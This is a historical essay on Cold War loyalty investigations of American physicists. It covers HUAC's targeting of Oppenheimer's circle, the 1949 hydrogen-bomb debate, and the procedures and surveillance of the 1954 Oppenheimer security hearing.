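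David Bohm had joined the Communist Party in 1942. He was teaching at Princeton when HUAC called him in May 1949, and he refused to answer questions, citing his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. *A Scholar Finally Gets His Due* (Graham, 2018) recounts that Princeton described his teaching as "zealous and effective" but suspended him when a grand jury charged him with contempt of Congress in 1950. A court acquitted him, but Princeton still did not keep him, and he left for Brazil in 1951.

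Rossi Lomanitz, another of the Berkeley group, also took the Fifth Amendment and also won his contempt case. Fisk University in Nashville had already withdrawn his contract. Lomanitz later said he understood why, as Fisk's first Black president feared that opponents would link Black people with Communists, but the graduate students who had come for the physics program begged him to keep it going. Lomanitz worked as a day labourer and lived with his wife near Oklahoma City in a one-room shack he had built from aircraft-engine crates.

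Robert Oppenheimer's brother Frank answered questions about himself and lost his job, while Oppenheimer's former students Bohm and Lomanitz stayed silent and were prosecuted. Both students won in court, but this did not restore their careers, because universities either did not wait for the verdicts or paid them little attention.

### Philip Morrison and Linus Pauling

Philip Morrison, also a former student of Oppenheimer's, had helped assemble the Nagasaki bomb and walked through the ruins of Hiroshima soon after the surrender. He wrote the chapter of *One World or None* that described an atomic attack on New York. At Cornell University he opposed loyalty investigations of scientists and spoke for the American Peace Crusade, a group that anticommunists considered a Communist front.

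*The Morrison Case*, by Altschuler and Kramnick, tells Morrison's story from the papers of Cornell's presidents. After HUAC named him in an April 1951 report on the "Communist peace offensive", the president's office received about 25 letters and calls from trustees. The acting president, Theodore Wright, asked him to stop sponsoring non-scientific student groups, to make clear that he did not speak for Cornell, and to stop appearing with known Communists. Morrison agreed to the first two requests but would not leave the Peace Crusade. Wright's advisers discussed dismissing him, but Wright judged him "an almost rabid pacifist", not a Communist, and let the matter drop.

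In 1953, a Senate subcommittee called Morrison to testify. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jenner Brings Obliging Witness Before Public*, he answered every question in closed session, including those about his years in the Communist Party, and the subcommittee then broke its own rule against putting cooperative witnesses on television. Morrison said he left the party in 1939. Sartori and Tsipis (2006), in *Philip Morrison*, put the break in 1942, which would be about when he joined the bomb project.

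The subcommittee's counsel also asked Morrison about his review of a book by P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist who argued that even a thousand atomic bombs would not by themselves decide a major war. Morrison agreed with that claim but insisted that there was still no defence against the bomb's effects on people. The US Senate's *Subversive Influence in the Educational Process* (1952) reproduces the whole review, which the chairman put into the record.

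Cornell's physicists voted in 1954 to make Morrison a full professor. The trustees questioned him under oath for two days and delayed their decision until January 1957. The full professors in physics threatened to recommend no more promotions until the trustees approved his. The board approved it but said that it "regrets and deplores" some of his activities. Morrison kept his job but agreed to limit his political activity.

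Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, was a member of Einstein's committee and spoke against the hydrogen bomb. He swore that he was not a Communist, and no one showed otherwise. In 1952 the State Department refused him a passport to attend a Royal Society meeting in London on the structure of proteins, saying the trip would not be in America's interests. It gave him a limited passport that summer after protests, and in 1954 it let him go to Stockholm to collect the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The department did not have to prove anything against Pauling, because the law then left passports largely to its discretion. The Senate subcommittee subpoenaed him in 1960 over his petition against nuclear tests.

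### Why HUAC called so many theoretical physicists

The historian David Kaiser counted the witnesses, hearings and days of testimony before HUAC from 1946 to 1955 for theoretical physicists, chemists, biologists, historians, economists, philosophers and political scientists. Theoretical physicists were the most frequent targets. Kaiser (2007), in *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War*, finds more than a dozen cases among them between 1948 and 1954, all connected to Oppenheimer.

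HUAC focused on theorists, although they did only a small part of the work on the bomb. The Manhattan Project employed over 125,000 people at more than 30 sites, and the hardest parts to copy were the factories and the practical skill of the people in them. Kaiser thinks the link to Oppenheimer may explain whom HUAC picked, and that some of the theorists may have been "collateral damage". He argues that the charges seemed believable because of how Americans imagined the atomic secret. Until 1948 politicians and journalists usually said that there was no secret, or that it lay in industrial know-how. In September 1948 HUAC announced that Scientist X had given a Communist agent a "complicated formula". After that, and more so after the arrest of the theorist Klaus Fuchs, the public came to think of the secret as something a person could write on paper. Theorists wrote formulas, so they seemed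 the most likely people to give it away.

The government's official account of the project in August 1945 could include only information of no use to a bomb-maker. That left mostly theoretical physics, which encouraged the mistaken belief that theorists had built the bomb. By April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was saying that such scientists had "an almost diseased yearning to remold the world".

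One of Kaiser's explanations, the FBI's wartime recording and the Communist circle at Berkeley, is enough to account for HUAC starting with Weinberg and his friends. The other, the changing idea of the atomic secret, better explains why newspapers and a judge then treated those cases as typical of young physicists.

### Did warning about the bomb raise the risk?

The table sorts the eight people by what their accusers mainly held against them. The last column is a judgement, and it is disputable for Pauling and Morrison because officials often treated peace campaigning as a Communist activity.

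| Person | Prominent in warning about the bomb? | Communist past | Means used | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condon | Yes | None shown | HUAC report, repeated reviews, loss of Navy clearance | Public warnings and support for exchange with Soviet scientists |
| Pauling | Yes | None shown; denied on oath | Refused passport | Public warnings and left-wing causes |
| Morrison | Yes | Admitted | University pressure, Senate subpoena, delayed promotion | Both |
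| Frank Oppenheimer | No | Admitted | HUAC hearing, loss of post | Past ties |
| Bohm | No | Member from 1942 | Contempt charge, loss of post | Past ties |
| Lomanitz | No | Associated with the party at Berkeley | Contempt charge, loss of posts | Past ties |
| Peters | No | Alleged; denied | Leaked testimony, obstacles to travel | Alleged past ties |
| Weinberg | No | Close to party officials | HUAC hearing, perjury charge, loss of post | Past ties and suspected spying |

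Past ties did the most damage. Four of the five people in the lower rows lost university posts, while the three prominent campaigners stayed in work, though Condon had trouble finding a university that would hire him. But the campaigners were also older or better known, and fame gave some protection. Hoover had the FBI collect derogatory information on Einstein for years, but according to the American Institute of Physics, he never found a case he felt safe making public.

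The eight cases are not independent, because six of the scientists belonged to one circle of friends. Morrison, Bohm, Lomanitz, Peters and Weinberg had all studied with Robert Oppenheimer, and Frank Oppenheimer was his brother. HUAC could work through that circle by asking each witness about the others. A similar circle at another university might have produced a different pattern.

A table of people who were attacked also cannot show how likely an attack was. Congress denounced only a handful of the Federation of American Scientists' many members by name, so an ordinary member who gave talks on international control ran little risk of a public attack. His risk of quietly losing a clearance may have been higher. The computer designer John Mauchly, who lost his clearance over a petition, would not be in any count of congressional witnesses.

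At Cornell, Hans Bethe taught in the same department as Morrison and often appeared beside him at forums on the bomb. Bethe publicly argued for sharing atomic information with other countries, but the trustees went after Morrison and left Bethe alone. Both men warned about the bomb, but Bethe had no Communist past and took no part in Morrison's peace conferences or his campaign against anticommunist laws. Morrison's opinions had drawn the trustees' attention in 1948 and 1949, before anyone publicly questioned him about the Communist Party. His campaigning therefore seems to have made him a target, and his past then gave his opponents something to use against him.

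Anticommunists had some grounds for suspecting peace groups, because the Soviet Union was backing an international peace campaign in 1950 and American Communists worked in it. But HUAC did not usefully distinguish people who followed Soviet policy from those who had reached similar conclusions after seeing Hiroshima.

Condon is the clearest case of a scientist whom Congress attacked chiefly for his views. Thomas attacked him in 1946 over the McMahon bill, and in 1948 HUAC used a speech about scientific cooperation as evidence against him. He also ran a government agency, which made him a far more useful target for a Republican committee in an election year than an equally outspoken professor would have been.

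The FBI secretly investigated a wider range of scientists than the public hearings did. *The G-Men and the H-Bomb*, by Schneir and Schneir, describes the search for atomic spies after Fuchs's arrest, using files released to the sons of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Agents noted as suspicious that Bethe had contributed to *One World or None* and that Weisskopf was active in a branch of the Federation. But they also called Edward Teller and Luis Alvarez, two of the keenest supporters of the hydrogen bomb, "excellent" suspects, and recorded that Teller's parents were thought to be living in Budapest.

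To measure properly how warning about weapons affected scientists' careers, a historian would have to compare campaigners and non-campaigners with similar political pasts and count how many in each group lost a clearance or a job. The evidence is in FBI and AEC records. When the Schneirs wrote in 1983, the FBI had not released most of its documents on these investigations, and many of those it had released were heavily censored.

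## How did advice against the hydrogen bomb become a security charge?

In December 1953 the AEC suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. He chaired the General Advisory Committee at the time, and the AEC had asked the committee for its opinion. The suspension came close to charging him with giving the government bad advice. Condon's accusers disliked his politics but never made that charge against him.

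### What the committee advised

In the 1940s, the plan for a hydrogen bomb was to explode an atomic bomb beside a mass of deuterium, a cheap heavy form of hydrogen, to ignite fusion in it. Adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, with no upper limit. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows how often the leading scientists changed their minds about this weapon. Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended it in 1944, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported slow research on it from 1947.

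The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made the question of whether to build a hydrogen bomb urgent. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a former banker and one of the five AEC commissioners, called for an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington to lobby for it, and Edward Teller circulated an appeal at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer disliked the campaign, but on 21 October he wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the GAC, that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed a report opposing the bomb's development. He later gave Conant much of the credit for changing his mind.

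The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report by asking for more atomic weapons. It wanted urgent studies of how to expand production of bomb material, and more work on battlefield bombs. But no member would endorse a high-priority program to develop the hydrogen bomb.

Some of the committee's reasons were technical. The deuterium would almost certainly not ignite without tritium, a much scarcer form of hydrogen that reactors had to make. No experiment short of exploding a bomb could settle whether a design worked. The committee still gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but it could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs. It also thought nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, so using it would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb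 had.

The members divided over what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and wrote that it "should never be produced". They argued that if the Russians built one and used it, America could reply with its large stock of atomic bombs, and that by not building one, America could set an example of limits on war. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other nations to pledge not to build it, and they expected American instruments to detect any test that broke the pledge.

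The difference mattered later because Oppenheimer's defenders often said he had opposed only a crash program. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes him conceding under questioning in 1954 that the statement he had signed "opposed the program". All eight members present shared a narrower opinion, that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment".

Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and one of the six, set out the military argument in a letter that December. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. DuBridge thought that about thirty atomic bombs would do as much damage to any real target as one Super. One Super would use the bomb material and reactor time needed for eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he judged the Super two or three times cheaper for the area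 destroyed, but he did not think that was enough to justify it.

Galison and Bernstein find gaps in the committee's reasoning. Fermi and Rabi implied that America would need the Super if the Soviets built one, and the other six implied that it would not, but neither group explained why. The members also did not explain why they wanted to renounce the weapon after supporting slow work on it for more than two years.

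### The case for building it

In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that if America alone renounced the bomb, the Soviet Union might easily become the only country to have it. He did not believe "a government of atheists" would hold back on moral grounds, or that the Kremlin would trust an American promise. If America renounced the weapon and then had to reverse its decision in a crisis, Moscow might conclude that America was preparing to attack. He also pointed out that some of the GAC's members had recommended research on fusion weapons in June 1945.

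Supporters of the Super warned that the Soviet Union might build it first. Teller wrote that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". Lawrence and Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that the Soviets had every reason to concentrate on the Super because they would struggle to match America in ordinary atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if America did not.

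The most thorough reply to the GAC was McMahon's November 1949 letter, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He asked why the Super deserved special moral objection if it could do no more than existing bombs, and how atomic bombs could be an adequate answer to it if it was a wholly new kind of destruction. He saw no moral difference between one bomb that burned 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that burned the same area. He added that nobody had protested when the AEC planned to have a Super by about 1958, yet the same advisers wanted to slow down now that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb three years earlier than expected.

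McMahon was right that the committee's arguments were in tension. Its members could have answered that a hydrogen bomb might be worse for civilians without being more useful in war, because Russia had few cities large enough to need it. The advocates were also right to doubt that the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint. Oppenheimer had told Alvarez over lunch that if America did not build the bomb, the Soviets would not either. But Klaus Fuchs had already given Soviet intelligence an outline of a hydrogen bomb in 1948, according to notes on the Brotherhood of the Bomb website.

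The majority's more important claim was that America would still be safe even if the Soviets developed the hydrogen bomb. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later judged the committee basically correct. Nobody can test that judgement, since both countries built the weapon.

### Truman's decision

On 9 November the AEC's commissioners advised Truman, three to two, against developing the Super for the time being. In *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*, Lilienthal (1949) worried that developing it would encourage Americans to see weapons of mass destruction as a cheap solution to their security problems. Strauss and his fellow commissioner Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the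 military agreed.

The argument was still secret. When the Washington Post reported it on 18 November, Truman forbade government employees and advisers to discuss it in public. The committee's members seem to have obeyed, so the opponents who knew the most detail took no part in the newspaper debate. Prominent supporters of the bomb outside the government, such as Bernard Baruch, were free to speak.

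Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer, his colleague on the 1946 control plan, but afterwards asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the public that he had directed the AEC to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

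### A new design and new quarrels

Truman had ordered a bomb that nobody knew how to build. Wellerstein (2019), in *John Wheeler’s H-bomb blues*, explains that Teller's favoured design looked increasingly unworkable, and that in March 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found another. An exploding atomic bomb gives off a burst of X-rays, which earlier designers had tried to get rid of. Teller and Ulam used it to squeeze the fusion fuel to a very high density before heating it. Oppenheimer quickly saw that this would probably work. The first full-scale device exploded on 1 November 1952, three years after the GAC estimated that success might take five years. It needed about 80 tons of refrigeration equipment, so no aircraft could carry it.

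Both sides felt vindicated, because the design that the GAC had doubted in 1949 had failed, but Teller had been right that physicists could build a hydrogen bomb fairly quickly. Supporters of the bomb still blamed Oppenheimer for the time they thought the country had lost.

Meanwhile, he was making new opponents in the Air Force. In 1951 he contributed to Project Vista, a study which concluded that large numbers of small atomic weapons would defend Western Europe better than hydrogen bombs alone. The next summer he played a minor part in a study at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that urged more spending on radar and air defence. The Air Force's prestige and budget depended on long-range bombers carrying ever larger bombs, and its leaders saw both studies as attacks on that strategy, though neither study called for disarmament.

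In April 1952 Acheson also appointed Oppenheimer to a panel on disarmament, which chose him as its chairman. Its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that America might offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. Because a test was hard to hide, America could check whether the Soviets kept their word without having to send inspectors. He offered this only as an illustration, but the panel turned it into a proposal to postpone the first test.

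The panel argued that a successful test would show Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible and push them to match it. It also thought hydrogen bombs would favour the Soviets, since America and its allies had more large cities to lose. Bush added that an outgoing president should not leave his successor a more dangerous world days before an election. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviets would use a test ban to catch up and then break it. In October the National Security Council dismissed the idea, and Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it.

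McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary, wrote years later in The New York Review of Books that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed". Neither government asked the other whether there was an alternative. The Soviets might well have refused, as they had refused inspection in 1946, but this proposal would have required much less of them.

### A secret history and a lost document

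In the spring of 1952, supporters of the hydrogen bomb began to give their account of its history. Teller told Acheson in April that Los Alamos had known since 1946 that the Super would work. He added that Fuchs had attended the conference on it, so the Soviets might know nearly as much as the Americans. Hans Bethe, who had opposed the weapon but gone to work on it after Truman's order, answered in secret memos that the successful design was "almost exactly the opposite" of the one Fuchs had heard about. If the Soviets had followed Fuchs's information, he wrote, they would have wasted their effort.

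William Borden, the young lawyer who ran the Joint Committee's staff, then had his assistants compile a history of their own. Arranging official documents by date made it look neutral, but Wellerstein points out that Teller had filled the official record with optimistic assessments. The 91-page history, finished in January 1953, named Oppenheimer as a main cause of delay. Borden wanted to show that the AEC, and Oppenheimer above all, had at least been negligent and might have sabotaged the program.

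One of the staff's best confidential sources was John Wheeler, who ran a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton. He was angry at what he called "the professional hand-wringers" who had held the work back. In early January the staff sent him six pages to check, covering the central ideas of the successful design. They marked the pages secret rather than top secret, which allowed them to use registered mail without an armed guard.

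Wheeler took the pages on an overnight train to Washington on 6 January and read them in his berth. In the morning he carried the envelope into the toilet, wedged it behind some pipes and left it there. He realised his mistake within minutes, but the pages were gone. The FBI searched extensively and never found them. Eisenhower, who took office two weeks later, was furious. He told his National Security Council that in the Army Borden would have been shot.

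The affair embarrassed the people accusing Oppenheimer of endangering the country. It also damaged Borden, who left the committee's staff in mid-1953 still convinced he was right.

### From suspicion to a "blank wall"

Strauss had his own reasons to want Oppenheimer out. They had disagreed about nearly every important atomic question since 1947. In 1949 Oppenheimer had made Strauss look foolish before a congressional committee by dismissing his fears about sending radioactive isotopes abroad for research. Early in 1953 Eisenhower admired the disarmament panel's final report, which urged the government to tell Americans more about the arms race. Strauss was alarmed that Oppenheimer was influencing a new president.

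According to the chronology *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Eisenhower made Strauss his adviser on atomic energy in March 1953, and Strauss promptly told him that he did not trust Oppenheimer. When Eisenhower chose Strauss to chair the AEC in June, Strauss replied that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program. But he was cautious about how to act. When Senator McCarthy considered an investigation, Strauss warned a leading Republican senator that "some of the so-called evidence will not stand up" and that the time was wrong.

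On 7 November Borden, by now a private citizen, sent J. Edgar Hoover a letter. Borden had studied Oppenheimer's security file since 1950 and collected nearly 400 questions about his background, conduct and advice. He concluded that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of the facts, but it still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. An AEC security official called the allegations "a rehash of old stuff".

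The day before Borden sent his letter, Eisenhower's Attorney General had publicly accused Truman of knowingly protecting a Soviet spy in the Treasury. After making that charge, the administration could not risk McCarthy discovering that it had ignored a similar one. Eisenhower heard about the letter on 2 December, and the next day he ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information. Nobody told Oppenheimer, who was in Europe after giving radio lectures for the BBC.

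On 21 December Strauss called Oppenheimer to his office. The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, formerly Groves's deputy, was also there. They showed Oppenheimer a draft list of charges but did not let him take it away. They raised the possibility of his resigning and gave him less than a day to decide.

### Old charges and a new one

Nichols's formal letter of 23 December suspended Oppenheimer's clearance under the Atomic Energy Act and Eisenhower's stricter order of that April. Most of its charges concerned the years from 1938 to 1943. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist causes, and his wife, his brother, a former fiancée and several of his students had been Communists or close to the party. When his friend Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French, approached him about passing information to the Soviets, Oppenheimer had refused, but he had given security officers a misleading account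 of the approach.

Officials had known nearly all of this for years. The FBI opened its file on Oppenheimer in March 1941, and Groves cleared him anyway. In 1947 Hoover sent the AEC a new summary, and the agency's chief security officer found the case unimpressive. Groves and Conant wrote in his support, and the AEC, with Strauss among its commissioners, kept his clearance in place. HUAC made the Chevalier story public that October. Executive Order 10450 gave officials a reason to re-examine these old facts.

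Nichols's last charge, which was new, was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 on moral and political grounds, and by claiming that it was not feasible and that the country lacked the people and facilities to build it. Nichols also alleged that Oppenheimer had kept up his opposition after Truman's decision, declined to cooperate fully, sent the GAC's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project, and persuaded other scientists not to join it. According to Nichols, all this had "definitely slowed down" the bomb's development.

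The charge was accurate in part, since Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb on moral and political grounds. The claim about feasibility was weaker, because Nichols's letter quoted the GAC's estimate that success was more likely than not. The claim about delay was the most doubtful. Nobody had a workable design before March 1951, and it is hard to show that more enthusiasm would have produced one sooner. In April 1954, after McCarthy said on television that the program had lost eighteen months, Eisenhower told reporters that he knew of no delay and that Strauss would have informed him of one. The Gray Board later concluded that Oppenheimer had not openly opposed the project after Truman's decision, though it still held his lack of enthusiasm against him.

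Five men signed the same 1949 statement against the hydrogen bomb as Oppenheimer. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon evil, and Bush and Dulles sat on the panel that wanted to postpone the test. The AEC charged none of them, although Strauss privately accused Conant of leaking information in 1950. None of them had a file like Oppenheimer's. His advice gave Strauss and Borden much of their motive to reopen his case, but they needed his past for grounds that a security board could accept, because a charge of giving unwelcome advice would have looked absurd on its own. Without the quarrel over the bomb, the AEC would probably have left his file closed, as it had since 1947.

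### Why he asked for a hearing

Oppenheimer could have resigned and avoided a hearing that would expose his private life and his friends' politics to hostile questions. He had left the GAC in 1952, and his clearance was due to expire at the end of June 1954. Strauss and Nichols hoped that he would resign quietly, which would satisfy McCarthy without angering other scientists.

On 22 December he refused to resign. He wrote to Strauss that resigning would mean agreeing that "I am not fit to serve this Government", which he had served for twelve years. He thought an unworthy man could not have spoken publicly in the name of science, as he often had. He also had little hope of keeping the charges private. James Reston, a New York Times reporter, learned of them in January, and McCarthy could have raised them at any time.

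The two sides made one more attempt to settle. In early March Strauss told Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, that he would try to have the charges withdrawn and the clearance temporarily restored if Oppenheimer offered to resign. Oppenheimer's side still saw resigning as an admission of guilt, and proposed instead that the AEC restore his clearance and not consult him until the clearance expired in June. Strauss and Nichols rejected that, and the hearing opened in Washington on 12 April.

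## How was the 1954 Oppenheimer hearing run, and why did he lose his clearance?

The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954, behind closed doors, in a temporary government building near the Washington Monument. Gordon Gray, president of the University of North Carolina and a former Secretary of the Army, chaired the three-member board. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. According to the chronology *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Lewis Strauss picked all three, largely because he thought they would vote against Oppenheimer. As chairman of the AEC, Strauss would also have a vote on the final decision. Gray said on the first day that the hearing was an inquiry and not a trial, but Oppenheimer faced a prosecutor without several of the protections that a defendant in court would have had.

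### A week alone with the files

From 5 to 9 April, without Oppenheimer present, the board read the secret files that the FBI and other agencies had compiled on him. The AEC's rules allowed this, but Roger Robb, the trial lawyer whom Strauss had hired to present the AEC's case, sat with the members while they read. The historian Richard Polenberg's edition of the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, describes the "sinking feeling" this gave Lloyd Garrison, Oppenheimer's lawyer. Garrison had asked to see the files, or at least to meet the board beforehand and answer its concerns in general terms, but the AEC refused both requests. The board read about 3,000 pages of files, as much as all the testimony it heard. Unlike a court, the AEC did not have to decide the case only on evidence presented in front of both sides.

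Garrison also had no security clearance. In January the AEC offered to hurry one through, but he wanted two colleagues cleared as well, because lawyers working together could hardly keep secrets from one another. When the AEC balked, he dropped his application. He changed his mind on 26 March, but the AEC said it could not finish the investigation in time, although it had cleared Robb in eight days. The defence had wasted two months, and the AEC made no effort to help it catch up. Four times during the hearing, officials sent Oppenheimer's lawyers out of the room because secret matters were coming up, which left him without counsel and broke the AEC's own regulations. A clearance would have let Garrison stay, but it would not have given him access to the FBI's reports.

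The AEC also decided which other documents the defence could have. In February Garrison asked for papers including the minutes of the AEC's 1947 decision to keep Oppenheimer's clearance, and Nichols refused. Robb, however, could have a secret document declassified on the spot and question a witness about it. Garrison complained in June that if officials could release a paper during cross-examination, they could have released it beforehand without harming the country. He thought ordinary lapses of memory had come across as evasion. Robb also refused to name his witnesses in advance, though Garrison had given him a list of his own.

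Campbell (1954), one of the AEC's five commissioners, thought the hearing was fair. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, he pointed out that Oppenheimer had received several extensions of time and had accepted the board's members when he could have objected to them. Oppenheimer also had four lawyers, who could call any witness and cross-examine anyone who testified against him. All of this was true, but Campbell probably did not know that Strauss and Robb were receiving reports of Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

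### What the FBI overheard

On 21 December, still deciding whether to resign or fight, Oppenheimer went from his meeting with Strauss to the office of Joseph Volpe, a former AEC lawyer, for advice. The FBI had bugged the office at Strauss's request. From 1 January agents also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and followed him. One day's report from that month covers his trip to Boston for a meeting of Harvard's overseers. Informants noted the taxi he shared and waited outside a dinner party until midnight. The FBI recorded that the host was a federal judge and that the guests included a former Republican governor of Massachusetts.

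The FBI agent in charge at Newark warned that the surveillance might reveal conversations between a lawyer and his client. His superiors replied that no criminal case was pending and that Oppenheimer might flee the country. On 7 April the agent reported that "absolutely no information of security interest" had come from the telephone tap, which mostly picked up dealings between Oppenheimer, his lawyers and their possible witnesses. Strauss asked the FBI to keep it going until after the hearing, because it had been "most helpful".

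The historian McMillan, quoted in the chronology, found that the FBI's liaison officer carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. The officer also passed Strauss's suggested questions to Robb. The wiretap revealed nothing about security but a great deal about the defence's plans, which helped Robb's side to win. In a criminal court it would probably have wrecked the prosecution's case.

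### The Chevalier incident

In the winter of 1942–43, shortly before leaving for Los Alamos, Oppenheimer spoke briefly in his kitchen with his friend Haakon Chevalier. Chevalier told him that George Eltenton, a British engineer who worked for Shell Oil, had a way of getting technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to have anything to do with it.

He then said nothing to the authorities for about eight months. In August 1943 he voluntarily went to Army security officers and warned them about Eltenton, but he did not tell them the truth about the approach. On 26 August he told Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, that an intermediary had contacted three people on the project, and he refused to name the intermediary. In September he told Groves that he would give the name if ordered to. Groves gave the order in December, and Oppenheimer named Chevalier.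 In 1946 he told the FBI that only he had been approached and that he had invented the other contacts to protect his friend. He gave the same account in 1954.

The Army had secretly recorded the interview with Pash, and Robb had the transcript. On 14 April he asked Oppenheimer whether he had told Pash the truth. Oppenheimer said he had not, and identified the three contacts as the false part. Robb then went through the old interview in detail. Oppenheimer could not remember everything he had said eleven years earlier, and Robb made each gap look like another deception. When Robb asked why he had done it, Oppenheimer answered, "Because I was an idiot." He also accepted Robb's description of the story as a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". He had admitted the lie before Robb produced the recording, but the surprise made him look like a habitual liar.

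The story he told Pash would have hurt him even under gentler questioning. If it was a lie, as he testified in 1954, he had committed a crime that carried up to ten years in prison, and if it was true, his testimony was perjury. He also conceded under oath that withholding Chevalier's name had held up an espionage investigation. He was still friends with Chevalier, and had dined with the Chevaliers in Paris in December 1953, the month the AEC suspended his clearance.

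Robb also used the incident against Oppenheimer's friends. When a witness vouched for him, Robb asked whether the witness would have reported such an approach promptly and truthfully, and nobody could easily say no. James Conant replied that he hoped he would have.

Nichols later also asked why anyone who wanted to protect an innocent friend would tell a lie that made the friend look guiltier. An intermediary who had contacted three scientists sounded more like part of a spy ring than a man who had made one remark in a kitchen.

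Oppenheimer may also have been protecting his brother, Frank. Groves testified that he always had the impression that Oppenheimer "wanted to protect his brother", who might have been part of the chain of contacts. Polenberg writes that Oppenheimer told Groves during the war that Frank was involved, after making him promise to tell nobody, and that Groves left Frank's name out of his reports. Robb did not ask Groves about this, though it meant that the head of the Manhattan Project had helped cover up part of the affair. If Frank was involved, Oppenheimer's sworn account in 1954 was still incomplete, but it remains unclear whether Chevalier ever spoke to Frank.

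### Twenty-seven hours of testimony

The burden of proof was on Oppenheimer, who had to persuade the board that he was not a security risk. He thought this required him to cooperate, even when Robb asked him which of his old friends had been Communists. After listing several names, he asked, "Is the list long enough?"

Oppenheimer would not express any doubt about his brother Frank, and Robb used this against him. When Robb asked how he had known, during the war, that Frank had left the Communist Party, Oppenheimer said that Frank had told him and that "in the case of a brother you don't make tests". Robb then got him to agree that a man's claim to have left the party did not prove he was safe, and asked whether Frank would be a good security risk now. Oppenheimer said he rather thought so. The board could take this as a second example of Oppenheimer putting someone he loved ahead of the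 security rules.

Robb also made Oppenheimer admit that in June 1943 he had spent a night with Jean Tatlock, his former fiancée, who had been a Communist. Robb presented this as carelessness with secrets, though John Lansdale, who had run security for the project, had concluded at the time that Oppenheimer's interest in her was romantic and not political.

Robb cast doubt on Oppenheimer's moral objections to the hydrogen bomb by reminding him that he had helped choose the targets in Japan. Robb implied that if Oppenheimer had no moral scruples about Hiroshima, his opposition to the hydrogen bomb must have had another motive, possibly sympathy for Russia. Oppenheimer said that he had felt "terrible" scruples about using the bomb on Japanese cities, though he had not voiced any before the bombing. Robb's argument was weak, because people often feel guilty only afterwards, and someone who regretted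 one weapon had more reason to oppose a much larger one.

About a week into the hearing, before most of Oppenheimer's witnesses had testified, Strauss told an FBI agent that the board could now only recommend revoking Oppenheimer's clearance.

### What the witnesses said

Forty people testified, 32 of them for Oppenheimer and eight for the AEC, according to the witness list in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. His side included Fermi, Rabi, Bethe, Conant, Vannevar Bush, the diplomat George Kennan and two former chairmen of the AEC. Time reported that one of these chairmen, Gordon Dean, was at first troubled by Oppenheimer's "very unpleasant early associations" but decided he was "a man of complete integrity". Lansdale, who had opened Oppenheimer's mail and had him followed during the war, also testified that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet.

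Bush told the board that Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions" and had dared to express them. Rabi thought the proceeding was unnecessary. He said Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and the government could stop asking for his advice if it did not want it.

Groves was on Oppenheimer's list of witnesses, but his testimony did Oppenheimer more harm than good. Groves stood by his wartime decision to appoint him and attributed Oppenheimer's silence about Chevalier to a schoolboy's reluctance to tell on a friend. Robb then asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer now. Groves answered that, under his reading of the Atomic Energy Act, "I would not clear Dr. Oppenheimer today."

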